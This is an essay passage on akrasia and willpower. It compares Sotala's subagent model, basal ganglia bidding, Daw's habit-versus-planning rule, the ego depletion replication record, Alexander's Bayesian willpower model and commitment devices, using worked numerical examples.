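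Other researchers would drop the division between intuition and deliberation. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, see little reason to keep it. If the two were distinct processes, instructions to deliberate should make more people follow rules step by step. *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (2026) instead explains both with one continuous process, in which deliberation only adjusts the information used. This is also a problem for Sotala's model, since his chains proceed step by step too.

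### Reason against impulse

Stanovich's theory clearly accommodates weakness of will. The autonomous systems pursue "short-leashed goals" unless something inhibits them, and a person's higher-level goals determine when to inhibit them. When Maud's alarm rings at six, staying in her warm bed serves a short-leashed goal, while getting up as she planned last night serves a higher-level one. She stays in bed because the inhibition fails or never starts.

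This picture fits less well when both sides of a conflict are reasoned, or when neither is. Suppose Maud has decided, after careful thought, both to run before work and to sleep eight hours a night. After a late evening, she can't do both, though neither aim is an impulse. On another morning, the smell of coffee may draw her out of bed while the warmth keeps her in it, with no reasoning on either side. If the mind has many subagents, both cases have the same form as the struggle between plan and warmth, but a theory with one reasonable system and one impulsive system has to assign one side of each conflict to the wrong system.

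Evans and Stanovich hold a less crude theory, which allows for many autonomous systems and several higher-level goals, so it can describe both of Maud's conflicts. But their distinction is about how a person thinks and doesn't specify what she wants. A commenter on Sotala's post warned that talk of System 1 and System 2 encourages people to confuse "motives" with "cognitive capacities". The commenter had used the distinction to make a "coercive-authoritarian attitude" towards themselves seem scientifically justified, which caused them a lot of pain.

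Deliberation can also support the impulse. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* includes justification among the functions of deliberation, along with controlling, generating and regulating responses. Maud may need as much working memory to justify staying in bed for ten more minutes as she needed to plan her morning. If her justification convinces her, staying in bed is no longer akratic by Davidson's definition.

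If self-control means reason overriding impulse, people who choose the more reasoned option should usually feel the impulse first, and keeping their working memory busy should make them give in more often. The closest tests offer little support for this. In the research on sharing money that De Neys reviews, limiting deliberation increased generous choices by only about 3% on average, and people whose final choice was selfish had usually made that choice from the start. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* applied the two-response method to tasks such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. People who answered correctly had often been correct from the start, so they had no mistake to override.

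But naming colours involves only one aim, and none of these experiments asked people to act on a plan they had made earlier. To test the override account of akrasia, researchers could ask people which option they judge better, record their first inclination under time pressure, and then see what they do after time to think. If those who keep to their plans were usually inclined to do so from the start, overriding an impulse would explain little of their self-control.

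The case for many subagents needs different evidence, showing that people act against their stated judgment even when both options are aims they have reflected on and they have plenty of time to think. Long indecision would not be enough, because a single set of preferences can explain it. In De Neys's example, Steve has to deliberate over dessert because he likes ice cream and cupcakes equally. The two-response experiments can't settle the matter because they record which answer people choose, not whether they still think the other one is better.

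## Sotala's account of akrasia as disagreement between subagents

In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala tries to explain why people readily reorder their chores when a friend points out a better way but find other changes much harder. He gives three conditions for changing one's behaviour. The mind as a whole must consider it likely enough that the new behaviour is better. No heavily weighted subagent may block the new behaviour as a bad idea. And the person must have enough slack, or room in her life, to find out how well it works.

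If any of these conditions fails, she carries on as before, even while thinking she should stop. Maud, pressing snooze at six, would say she knows she ought to get up, but on Sotala's account only some of her subsystems believe it.

### Protectors and exiles

In Sotala's account, the default planner is the subagent that looks for the best thing to do and then does it. Subagents called protectors block behaviour resembling something that once ended badly, and they can overrule the planner. Exiles hold painful memories and send fear or pain into consciousness when something in the present resembles the original event. Sotala introduced protectors and exiles in *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* through the story of a robot, which he offered as a toy model and not as a description of the brain.

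A protector may be right. Suppose a man can't bring himself to disagree with his manager and despises himself for it. If the manager really does punish dissent, keeping quiet may be the better strategy. In that case the man is coherent in Sotala's looser sense, even though he feels weak-willed.

Problems start when a protector avoids one bad outcome by causing another. The planner may notice this, but it can't overrule the protector or directly access the protector's goals. Sotala suggests that the mind then adds a second protector to deal with the harm the first one causes.

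Sotala's example is Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe, and so agreed to whatever they asked. As an adult he says yes to so much that he has no time for himself, but saying no still feels dangerous. A second protector steers him away from situations where anyone might ask him for something. When people ask anyway, a third protector makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not keeping his promises. He goes on saying yes and apologising afterwards, until people stop asking him to do anything important.

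Sotala thinks that most people's stacks of protectors work tolerably well, leaving people with a few minor neuroses. They work badly for people who get punished for almost any mistake, or whose circumstances have changed since the protectors formed. One protector then sets off another, and the planner hardly gets a chance to act. Sotala thinks people can escape this pattern by going back to the memory behind a protector and checking whether the danger still exists. This method depends on the brain's ability to change old emotional memories.

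Eric is an invented character, and the last stage of his story has a simpler explanation: he is tired because he agrees to do too much. If his exhaustion is a way of getting out of promises, it should deepen when people accept it as an excuse and ease when they don't, even if his workload stays the same, whereas exhaustion from overwork should rise and fall with his workload.

The evidence for protectors comes mainly from therapy. Kseib (2021), in *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'*, interviewed Richard Schwartz, the founder of IFS, who said he had found parts through decades of research and clinical work. Schwartz believes that people are born with their parts and that trauma forces some of them into harmful roles, whereas Sotala thinks the mind can create new protectors as it needs them. Therapy sessions can't easily settle this disagreement, or even show that parts exist,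 because the therapist tells the client what to look for, which gives the client a good reason to find it. In *What Is Going On In IFS?*, Scott Alexander imagines a therapist asking a client to look inside for the part that is sabotaging a relationship. The client is supposed to discover, not invent, a snake called Sabby who has been guarding against heartbreak.

### Bids in the basal ganglia

Sotala's other main example is a bad habit with no painful memory behind it. He has got used to checking social media whenever he is bored. Boredom is the cue, looking at the phone is the behaviour, and finding something interesting is the reward. He remembers that when he was bored, his mind used to wander and come up with ideas, and he thinks this was worth more. He tries to resist, but the urge grows and eventually he looks.

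Sotala explains this using a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help control movement. McHaffie, Stanford and colleagues (2005), in *Subcortical loops through the basal ganglia*, note that an animal's systems for feeding and escape share the same muscles, so it needs a way to stop them from acting at once. In the solution they describe, a central selector inhibits every system by default. Each system sends the selector a bid, which is stronger when the situation is more urgent for that system. The selector then stops inhibiting the strongest bidder, which gets control of the muscles it needs. Sotala gives the example of a diner in Jurassic Park whose hunger wins every contest until two velociraptors come in through the window.

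In the phone example, boredom sets off a strong bid for looking at the phone, because looking has been rewarding many times before. Sotala suggests that the person first practise noticing the urge, perhaps for several weeks, because otherwise the old habit often takes over before any other system has responded. Noticing puts the urge into the global workspace, where a goal-directed subagent can respond with a bid for something else, such as attending to pleasant sensations in the body and then letting the mind wander. If this feels better than the phone, the brain gradually gives the new habit's bids more weight. Vividly imagining the benefits of a new habit can produce further bids, but only to the extent that the person believes the benefits are likely.

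Sotala also suggests that the brain gives some concerns, such as survival, more weight than others. The strength of a bid then depends on both how confident a subsystem is that an action is best and how important its concern is. If Eric's planner is 90% sure that he should refuse a request, and its concern has a weight of 1, its bid is 0.9. A protector might put only a 20% probability on refusal being a disaster, but if avoiding disaster has a weight of 10, its bid to agree is 2, and Eric agrees to the request. This would explain how someone can think a fear is probably groundless and still act on it. However, Sotala gives no way of measuring the weights, so one can always choose them afterwards to fit what Eric did.

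The idea that the basal ganglia help select between competing actions has held up well. Coizet and Ambroggi (2024), in *Subcortical Contribution to the Role of the Basal Ganglia in Action Selection*, say this role is widely accepted. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* treats feeding and defence as systems that compete for control of behaviour. McHaffie and colleagues could also point to simulations, and to a mobile robot that chose its actions with a selector modelled on the basal ganglia. But their detailed example concerned shifts of gaze. They proposed that the same circuitry could also choose between actions and between overall goals, and Sotala's account of akrasia depends on this more ambitious proposal.

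### Habits and plans

Bidding alone doesn't explain why some old habits change quickly and others hardly at all. To account for this, Sotala draws on the distinction between goal-directed and habitual actions, which psychologists can test in animals. *Goal-directed and habitual control in the basal ganglia* (Redgrave, Rodriguez et al., 2010) defines an action as goal-directed if it depends on the value of the expected outcome, and habitual if a stimulus triggers it regardless of that value. In one test, an experimenter teaches an animal to press a lever for food, then lets it eat its fill of that food. Pressing then declines if it was goal-directed but continues as before if it was habitual. In a second test, the experimenter sometimes delivers food when the animal hasn't pressed the lever, and again only goal-directed pressing declines.

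Long practice and stress both shift control of behavior from goals to habits. Chronically stressed rats, for example, stop responding to changes in the value of the reward they are working for. This is the best support for Sotala's condition about slack, because it suggests that people under constant pressure may keep to routines that no longer benefit them. Redgrave and colleagues also report that habits form more readily when a reward becomes available after a period of time than after a fixed number of responses. Social media probably resembles the first arrangement, since new posts appear over time regardless of how often someone checks.

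The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed a rule for which kind of control wins. As *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on the competition* sets it out, a planning system and a habit system each estimate the value of every available action, and each estimate has a variance, which measures how uncertain it is. If *P*(*a*) is the planner's estimate for action *a* and *H*(*a*) is the habit system's, the brain uses

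*V*(*a*) = *P*(*a*) if var *P*(*a*) < var *H*(*a*), and *H*(*a*) otherwise.

It then chooses between the actions, favouring those with higher values. With some invented numbers, the phone example might look like this:

| Action | Planner's estimate (variance) | Habit system's estimate (variance) | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the phone | 3 (4) | 5 (1) | 5 |
| Let the mind wander | 4 (4) | 2 (9) | 4 |

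The planner's value for wandering is higher than its value for checking the phone, but Sotala will probably check the phone because the habit system's estimate of the phone's value has lower variance. If experience reduced the variance of the planner's estimate for the phone to below 1, the planner's value of 3 would replace the habit system's value of 5, and wandering would become the more likely choice.

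*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* explains why habits tend to take over eventually. The habitual and goal-directed systems are both uncertain when they lack experience, but the goal-directed system is also uncertain because it can't work through every consequence of every choice. Practice reduces this second kind of uncertainty less than the first.

Sotala finds that he can change even an entrenched habit fairly quickly if the new one is clearly better, because he soon notices the improvement. Change is harder when the evidence is mixed. For example, unhealthy food has tasted good every time he has eaten it, but he knows of its risks only from studies. Distant rewards may never arrive. Looking at his phone is usually worse than letting his mind wander, but he sometimes finds an article that gives him a new idea, and it is excellent for escaping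 uncomfortable thoughts.

Later experiments on people partly support this use of Daw's rule. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, disrupted this region on the right side of the brain. Their participants then relied more on past rewards and less on planning. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, people planned more as a task became more complex, but fell back on past rewards when it was both complex and uncertain. This fits Sotala's claim that uncertainty favours old responses, but it also shows that factors other than the two systems' relative certainty matter. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* applies a similar rule to obsessive-compulsive disorder, estimating each system's reliability from its past errors.

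Neuroscientists don't all agree that the two systems compete. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review from 2013, called for much more work on how the brain chooses between them and described designs in which they need not compete. *Hierarchical Action Control* argues that they collaborate. If so, Sotala's planner might decide to do something about his boredom and call on the habit of reaching for the phone, instead of being outbid by it.

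Even if Daw is right, his two systems have the same goals and use different methods to estimate the value of the same rewards. His model therefore shows how a mind with a single set of goals could act against its own planning. McHaffie's bidders have different goals, but the model doesn't require an animal to judge that the winning action is a mistake. Sotala's account combines the two models, but the experiments support them only separately. Like the two-response experiments on reasoning, these experiments recorded only choices.

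### What could refute the account?

If Maud's failure to get up is the only evidence that some subagent disagreed, Sotala's account has the same weakness as Alexander's U and C: a theorist can fit it to almost any behaviour. Sotala adds to the difficulty by writing that when an old behaviour persists, the system's overall judgment is that it should persist. On this account, whatever Maud does is what her mind as a whole judged best. This comes close to the economists' view that preference is choice, which makes akrasia impossible. Sotala can still call Maud akratic, but only by treating her stated judgment as the judgment of a part of her.

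Testing the account requires evidence of the opposing subagent other than the failure itself. If the account is right, people should drop a habit sooner when they quickly get clear evidence that the alternative is better, though Sotala supports this only from his own experience. And if a protector is blocking an action, removing the danger should help more than raising the reward. For example, if a student can't hand in essays because a teacher once humiliated her over one, anonymous marking should help her more than a prize would. If a modest prize worked just as well, there would be little reason to suppose that she had a protector.

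The test with the lever and the food would also be informative. If Sotala has just read everything new on his phone, gets bored a minute later and reaches for it again, his behaviour isn't responding to what he can expect to find there, so it is hard to say that the process behind it "disagrees" with him about whether looking is a good idea. Sotala answers that a strong habit reflects a great deal of past evidence in its favour. That may be true of how the habit formed, but a process that ignores the action's current value does not evaluate what is best now.

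Some failures to act may not involve an opposing subagent. In a long-standing model that Redgrave and colleagues describe, the loss of dopamine in Parkinson's disease makes the basal ganglia inhibit movement too strongly. A patient who can't start walking isn't akratic, because he isn't choosing to stand still, but his basal ganglia can hold back the action even if no other system opposes it. Maud's plan might fail in a similar, milder way if the bid for getting up is too weak to lift the inhibition. Sotala could reply that staying in bed has a bid of its own, but he would need evidence for it besides the fact that she stays in bed.

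### Eby's objection

P. J. Eby, a longtime LessWrong commenter who works with clients to change their behaviour, considers agency an unnecessary hypothesis. He argues that we can explain akrasia by assuming only that the brain can activate several programs at once and that consciousness helps manage the conflicts between them. He also argues that protectors don't need goals. Some experiences are so painful that people learn to do whatever keeps them out of mind, such as denying them, distracting themselves or trying to be perfect. For this, the brain needs ways of learning and a few built-in responses, such as punishing others or signalling distress, but not a new agent for each problem.

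Eby thinks that crediting habits with intelligent purposes causes practical problems. It makes people misread their habits, just as programmers who keep in mind what a program is supposed to do have trouble seeing what it actually does. He also compares the brain to a very sophisticated chatbot that can imitate real or imaginary characters. If he is right, someone who tries to negotiate with a part may get fluent answers whether or not the part exists. Someone who blames another part for wanting to surf the net can also feel morally superior to it while continuing to surf.

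Sotala replied in October 2019, agreeing that IFS makes parts sound too much like people. He said that it had slightly misled him too, and wondered whether to rename his sequence. But he argued that talk of agents and talk of rules often describe the same mechanism. One can say that a part looks out for threats and acts when it finds one, or that a stored pattern triggers an action when something matches it. He thought the second description just explains how the first is implemented. Eby answered that this conceded his point, since a reductive explanation is supposed to describe the implementation.

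They also disagreed about which way of thinking is more useful. Sotala wanted to overwrite his habits when he thought of them as irrational rules, but he got better results when he thought of them as well-meaning parts and asked what they might be right about. Eby replied that recognising a habit as the best response the person could learn at the time can bring the same benefit without the idea of parts. He also pointed out that therapies that never mention parts can work. This shows that a therapist can do without the idea, but not that the idea is false. Neither had a controlled comparison, and both argued largely from their own experience and that of people they had worked with.

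By 2022 Sotala was describing parts in terms much closer to Eby's, as processes activated by "a combination of innate and learned rules". He also conjectured that such a process includes a partial snapshot of the brain's state when the person learned it. Someone talking to a part that formed at the age of six would then, in a sense, be talking to a six-year-old. A year later he said he still agreed with the general picture.

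Explaining a person's behavior with subagents can lead to different predictions than explaining it with rules. The choice makes no difference for a thermostat, which does the same thing whether or not we say it "wants" the room to be warm. Suppose Sotala leaves his phone at home and gets bored. If a subagent is seeking relief from uncomfortable thoughts, and can plan, it should soon send him to the television or the fridge. If boredom merely triggers the movement of reaching for his phone, he will reach into an empty pocket. He might still learn to use the television instead, but he would first have to discover by chance that it helps.

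## Willpower after ego depletion: Alexander's Bayesian model

Most people would say that Maud snoozes because she lacks willpower, without mentioning subagents or stored rules. Psychologists once had a popular theory of what willpower is. After its main results failed to replicate, Scott Alexander proposed his own.

The popular theory was ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next. In the best-known experiment of *Ego depletion* (1998), by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, some people had to eat radishes instead of tempting chocolates. They then gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles than people who hadn't had to control what they ate. Later experiments typically followed the same design, in which one group did a task that demanded self-control while the other did an easier version, and then both groups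 did a second task that demanded self-control.

*The Strength Model of Self-Control* compared self-control to a muscle that tires with use, and named blood glucose as an important part of its energy. On this hypothesis, parts of the brain sometimes use glucose faster than the body can replace it. But *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy* points out that tasting glucose without swallowing it can reduce the depletion effect. The original glucose paper also reported nine confirmations in nine studies, more than studies of that size should produce even if the hypothesis is true.

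Ego depletion was never a good explanation of Maud's case anyway, because at six in the morning she has hardly had a chance to use any self-control.

### The replications

In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined the results of 198 published ego depletion experiments with 10,782 participants. The average effect was *d* = 0.62, meaning that the average scores of the depleted and control groups differed by 0.62 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 73% of the depleted group would do worse than the average member of the control group. Hagger recalls in *Developing an open science ‘mindset’* that his own lab had struggled to replicate the effect, while many others reported success.

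Such an average is too high if journals mostly publish successes. A sign of this bias is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, because a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, found strong signs of the bias in Hagger's data, and when they corrected for it the effect was no different from zero. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something* objects that a later meta-analysis by critics left out most of the published work and still got an average effect of 0.43 from its broadest sample. That doesn't answer the criticism, because the 0.43 isn't corrected for publication bias.

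Replications by many labs avoid the problem because the researchers fix the procedure in advance and report the result whatever it is. Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis led the first large one, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016). In 23 labs with 2,141 participants, the effect was *d* = 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). According to Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory*, all but one of the labs had expected to find at least a small effect.

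Baumeister had suggested the computer task that the labs used. Afterwards he and Kathleen Vohs called the decision to use a mostly untested procedure "foolish", and said the organisers had rejected all the methods he preferred. The two promised to run a replication with better methods.

Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, reported results from 3,531 people in 36 labs. Some participants crossed out either every letter *e* on a page or only those that met a complicated rule about neighbouring vowels, then tried to trace figures, most of which were impossible to trace. Others wrote a story, either freely or without using the letters *a* and *n*, then answered questions such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon. The overall effect was *d* = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were about four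 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of around 0.30.

The results of the story task fit the theory especially poorly. People said that writing without the letters *a* and *n* took far more effort than writing freely (*d* = 3.09), but it made almost no difference to their answers afterwards (*d* = 0.01).

Vohs and colleagues had excluded 30% of the participants under rules they set in advance. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, though the data then favoured neither hypothesis. Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, complains that an editor made researchers bury the positive result of a mixed replication in a supplementary file. If he means this replication, the complaint is unfair, because the abstract reports the positive result.

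Baumeister also argues that most failed replications never tested the theory, because they didn't put people in a depleted state. Vohs's study gives this some support, since its demanding tasks increased fatigue only modestly (*d* = 0.24) and the depletion effect seemed larger in people who reported more fatigue. But the researchers asked about fatigue after the second task, so a bad experience with the puzzles could have influenced the answers. Mlynski, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Control Following Prior Exertion*, found no drop in performance among 172 people even though both self-reports and blood pressure indicated that the first task had worked as intended.

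The best evidence for the defenders also came in 2025, when Dang, Xiao and colleagues made the first task much longer in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on an antisaccade task, which requires looking away from a flash that naturally draws the eye. They then did a task in which they had to respond to some signals and hold back for others. Across 14 samples with 2,078 participants, the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35, with almost no variation between samples. An earlier project, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, had found an effect of only 0.10 in 12 labs.

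Baumeister thinks the new result should settle the question. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, accepts the result but thinks Dang and colleagues found ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for over a century. The original theory held that a few minutes of resisting biscuits could exhaust a special resource. In Inzlicht's view, the new experiment does not rescue the vast majority of the roughly thousand studies that relied on such brief tasks.

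The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) had already given up the idea that the brain runs out of fuel. Baumeister now holds that tired people conserve their energy, since they can perform well again when given a good enough incentive. Inzlicht likewise describes tired people as less willing to make an effort, not unable to. If incentives can restore self-control, a theory of willpower has to explain how the brain decides whether an effort is worth making.

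### Effort as a cost

Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the feeling of effort reflects opportunity cost, the value of whatever else one could be doing. A student's attention is limited, so she can't use it for anything else while she works on an essay. The essay feels like more effort when the alternatives are more attractive.

Alexander objects that his own reluctance doesn't track real opportunity costs. He feels no reluctance to play the computer game *Civilization* for ten hours, but great reluctance to spend five seconds putting away dishes. Kurzban could reply that reluctance depends on how rewarding the brain expects the alternatives to be, and the game is more rewarding to miss than the dishes are. This explains why the dishes feel worse, but hardly why five seconds of them should feel so much worse. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Possible explanations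 for opportunity costs of feeling too exhausted to do anything* suggests that the brain's estimates may simply be wrong, because they evolved for life in a jungle. That may be true, but the theory then predicts little unless it specifies which estimates will be wrong. *Kurzban et al. on opportunity cost models of mental fatigue* mentions another gap in the theory, that some tasks seem inherently more boring than others.

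In Amitai Shenhav and colleagues' theory of the expected value of control, the brain estimates what each level of effort would gain, subtracts the cost of that effort, and chooses the level with the highest result. Suppose a prize is worth 10, and a light effort costs 1 and wins it 40% of the time, while a hard effort costs 4 and wins it 60% of the time. Light effort is worth 4 − 1 = 3 and hard effort 6 − 4 = 2, so the person chooses light effort. If the prize doubles, the values become 7 and 8, and she chooses hard effort. This fits the finding that incentives can restore a tired person's performance. The theory leaves open why effort has a cost, which *Cognitive Control* describes as a matter of continuing research.

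Personality studies also count against the idea that willpower works like a muscle. People who score high on self-control questionnaires report using less self-control from moment to moment, so they don't seem to succeed by winning more inner struggles. They may want different things, or have arranged their lives to meet fewer temptations.

### Three sources of evidence

Eleven years after dividing the mind into U and C, Alexander proposed a different model in *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower* (2021). In this model, three processes compete to determine what a person does. The first is a prior, or starting assumption, in favour of staying still. The second is a reward learner, which favours whatever has brought the most reward in the past. The third is conscious judgment about the right thing to do. Each supplies evidence to the basal ganglia, which weigh bids in Sotala's account. The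 basal ganglia combine the evidence into a best guess about which action is most valuable, and the person takes that action.

Alexander gives no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate how his model could work. In Bayesian reasoning, one multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by a factor for each independent piece of evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each total here is the log-odds that an action is better than staying still, which scores 0.

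| Action | Prior | Reward | Judgment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play a computer game | −3 | +4 | 0 | +1 |
| Do homework | −3 | 0 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| Do homework due tomorrow | −3 | 0 | +4.5 | +1.5 |

A prior of −3 corresponds to odds of about 1 to 20, so without a reason to move, the student stays on the sofa. Homework scores above 0, so she would do it if the only alternative were to sit there, but she plays the game because it scores higher. When the teacher announces that she will fail unless she hands in the work tomorrow, judgment adds one more point to homework's score, which puts it above the game's.

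The model allows akrasia in the strict sense. The student can judge throughout that homework is better and still not do it, because her judgment is only one of the things that decide what she does. Alexander similarly explains why some alcoholics quit only after they "hit bottom". They already have good reasons to stop, but their reward learners favour alcohol so strongly that only overwhelming reasons are enough.

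To demonstrate the prior, Alexander asks readers to wiggle a finger, wave an arm, jump up and down, and then roll around on the floor, each for one second. He expects most to stop before the jumping, although it takes no longer than the wiggling. Similarly, Maud needs little evidence to reach for the snooze button and much more to get her whole body out of bed, which can explain why she stays there without assuming a subagent that opposes getting up.

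One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Alexander's post did stop after the arm, but thought this was because they wanted to keep holding an iPad. The same commenter often feels eager to do more in the middle of exercise, which is hard to explain if the brain always favours stillness. Another commenter suggested a broader prior in favour of whatever one is already doing. If the student is already playing, the game would then keep its +4 with no penalty, while homework would still start from −3 and reach only 1.5 even with a deadline tomorrow. She should therefore find it much easier to start her homework while sitting bored than in the middle of a game, which anyone could test.

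The broader prior might also help explain an observation from the comments about scripts. Someone had twice failed to leave a study group as planned. The third time, they arrived with the exact sentence written out, said it, and left. The script saved no muscular effort, so a prior on physical stillness can't explain why it helped. The commenter took such cases as evidence that the mind has subparts, reasoning that composing a sentence needs more of them to cooperate than reciting one does. A simpler suggestion in the replies was that every choice is also a chance to give up, and a script removes several choices.

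Alexander's model doesn't include fatigue, so it doesn't predict the effect that Dang and colleagues found. One could add fatigue by having a long effort increase the pull of the game from +4 to, say, +5, an approach that *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* supports. *Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution*, which describes four preregistered studies with 686 participants, suggests another approach, in which tired people act on less evidence.

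### Stimulants and antipsychotics

Alexander bases his case largely on the effects of drugs that alter dopamine, a chemical messenger. He proposes that dopamine represents how strong a piece of evidence is, in decisions as well as in beliefs and perceptions. Stimulants raise dopamine in the frontal cortex, and people who take them can study for longer. Some also become overconfident, like cocaine users who are sure they can outrun a police car, and some who abuse stimulants hear voices. Antipsychotics lower dopamine, and low doses may slightly weaken willpower. Patients on very high doses, which doctors no longer use, might sit motionless without eating or even shifting to avoid pressure sores.

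The invented numbers fit the effect of antipsychotics well. If a drug halves all the evidence but leaves the prior alone, the game falls to −1 and homework to −1.25, so the student does neither. The numbers fit stimulants less easily. If a stimulant made all evidence 50% stronger, the game would rise to 3 and homework only to 2.25, so the student would be even more motivated to play. The drug helps her study only if it strengthens judgment more than reward. If it strengthens judgment alone, homework scores 2.25 and the game stays at 1. Alexander does say that the frontal cortex contains a disproportionate share of the conscious processes, so his explanation depends on the drug acting mainly there.

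Other accounts of dopamine fit the same facts. The title of a 2020 paper by Westbrook and colleagues, listed in Gwern's *‘willpower’ directory*, states that dopamine promotes cognitive effort by "biasing the benefits versus costs of cognitive work". On that view, a stimulant makes homework seem more worthwhile without making the student more certain of anything. The motionless patients may also have a problem with movement itself, as in Parkinson's disease.

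Alexander's best reply is that his theory also explains the overconfidence and the voices, which a theory about the burden of effort does not. But those examples come from cocaine users and people who abuse stimulants, while the improvement in studying comes from people on ordinary prescriptions. A fairer test would give the same people the same modest dose and measure both their persistence at a dull task and their confidence in simple perceptual judgments with nothing at stake. If dopamine represents strength of evidence, the people who persist longest should also gain the most confidence.

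### Is "evidence" different from a bid?

Sotala replied to the post, saying he wasn't sure Alexander's model differed substantially from his own. In both, several systems support different actions and the basal ganglia choose between them. He had not thought of dopamine as representing the strength of a bid, but saw no difficulty in adding this to his model. Another commenter argued that an internal market is one way to carry out Bayesian calculations, so the brain could be doing both.

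Sotala noticed one gap in Alexander's model. Alexander mentions only evidence, whereas Sotala's bids depend on importance as well as probability, which is how Eric's protector can outbid his planner over an unlikely disaster. Alexander can answer that his hypotheses are about which action is most valuable, and that avoiding an unlikely disaster can make an action the most valuable. But then some part of the brain must already have multiplied the disaster's probability by its harm, and the "evidence" that part submits is a bid in Sotala's sense.

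A further objection was that the word "evidence" adds nothing unless the brain actually applies Bayes's rule. In Bayesian reasoning, the strength of evidence depends on how much likelier it would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false, so it can't be adjusted at will. A student who takes a stimulant has learned nothing new about her homework, so if her old reasons now move her more, the weight her brain gives them has changed. Alexander partly accepts this when he compares the effect to false confidence and writes that the drug raises the "apparent" level of evidence. That makes the drugged brain a faulty Bayesian, and much of his support for the theory comes from such errors in weighing evidence.

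One commenter found a prediction that depends on the model being literally Bayesian. Someone who gets advice from several sources should learn which of them to trust. If judgment favors homework, reward wins, and the student regrets her evening, her brain should give judgment more weight the next time. This differs from the familiar idea that diligence grows when it brings good results, because here she was never diligent. Long-term procrastinators have had many such evenings, so if they still procrastinate, their brains have apparently not made this adjustment. Alexander could say that the game felt good at the time and the regret came too late to affect learning. Sotala had already suggested that the brain may give extra weight to the subsystems that have predicted best, so he would face the same question.

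Another commenter thought the rival explanation from discounting, that people overweight whatever is close at hand, was simpler, but admitted that it doesn't explain why drugs that alter beliefs should also alter willpower. The claim that they do remains the most distinctive one in Alexander's favour.

### The dishes

Alexander had two complaints about explaining weak willpower with subagents. In the typical story, as he described it, a student can't study because part of her wants to be a musician, and enough therapy reconciles that part with the one that wants good grades. He thought this worked much better in therapy books than in real life. He also asked what childhood trauma could have made his subagents so averse to doing dishes.

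On the first point, Sotala answered that in his experience the methods work roughly as well as the books suggest, though solving one problem often reveals a deeper one, some problems lie behind many defences, and the whole process can take years. He thought the books describe real and fairly common successes but leave out the long, messy cases because those make poor teaching examples. Readers would therefore expect faster results than most clients get, so Sotala's answer concedes much of Alexander's complaint.

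Sotala said that an aversion to doing the dishes doesn't require trauma. A child whose parents order her around may come to dislike chores in general. Another child may learn that being helpless gets better results than being independent, and a third may pick up a parent's distaste for washing up. Sotala had seen variations of all these patterns in himself or in others. He added that the last two are easy to restate in Bayesian terms, as a prediction that independence turns out badly and a belief that doing the dishes is bad.

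His model can also work without any such history. As with his phone habit, putting the dishes away may lose to the sofa simply because the sofa has been rewarding and putting the dishes away never has. Alexander's objection therefore works against protectors but not against bids.

Alexander's explanation is simpler for an aversion as common as this one, because washing dishes offers almost no reward and requires getting up for nearly everyone, whatever their parents were like. His model has more difficulty explaining someone who happily takes out the rubbish and sweeps the floor but avoids the dishes. If the chores are equally dull and take similar effort, the prior and the reward learner should affect them in much the same way, so a particular bad association becomes a better explanation. Researchers could ask people to rate chores for effort and tedium, then check whether differences in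 how long they put off each chore that the ratings don't explain match their childhood memories of it. A parent's account would be better still, because people can easily invent childhood memories.

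## Commitment devices: Beeminder and binding one's later self

Maud could give her neighbour $30 tonight and agree to get it back only if she is up at six. This would be a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts or penalises a later choice one expects to regret. She can set it up without knowing whether a subagent, a habit or a prior in favour of lying still keeps her in bed, as long as she expects to stay there.

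### Why plans reverse

The usual argument for commitment devices starts from discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. If each day of delay took the same fraction off a reward's value, people would not change their minds just because time passed. But experiments on people and other animals often find a hyperbolic curve instead:

*V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*)

Here *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay, and *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 per day, and someone can have either 60 on day 10 or 100 on day 12.

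| Seen from | 60 on day 10 | 100 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Day 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Day 9 | 30 | 25 |
| Day 10 | 60 | 33.3 |

She plans to wait for the 100, but her preference reverses after day 8. An immediate penalty of 30 for taking the smaller reward would reduce that reward's value to 30 on day 10. She would then value the 100 at 33.3, so she would keep to her plan. She has to arrange the penalty by day 8, while she still wants it, and it has to be more than 26.7. With a penalty of 20, she would still take the smaller reward and end up with 40, less than she would have had without the penalty.

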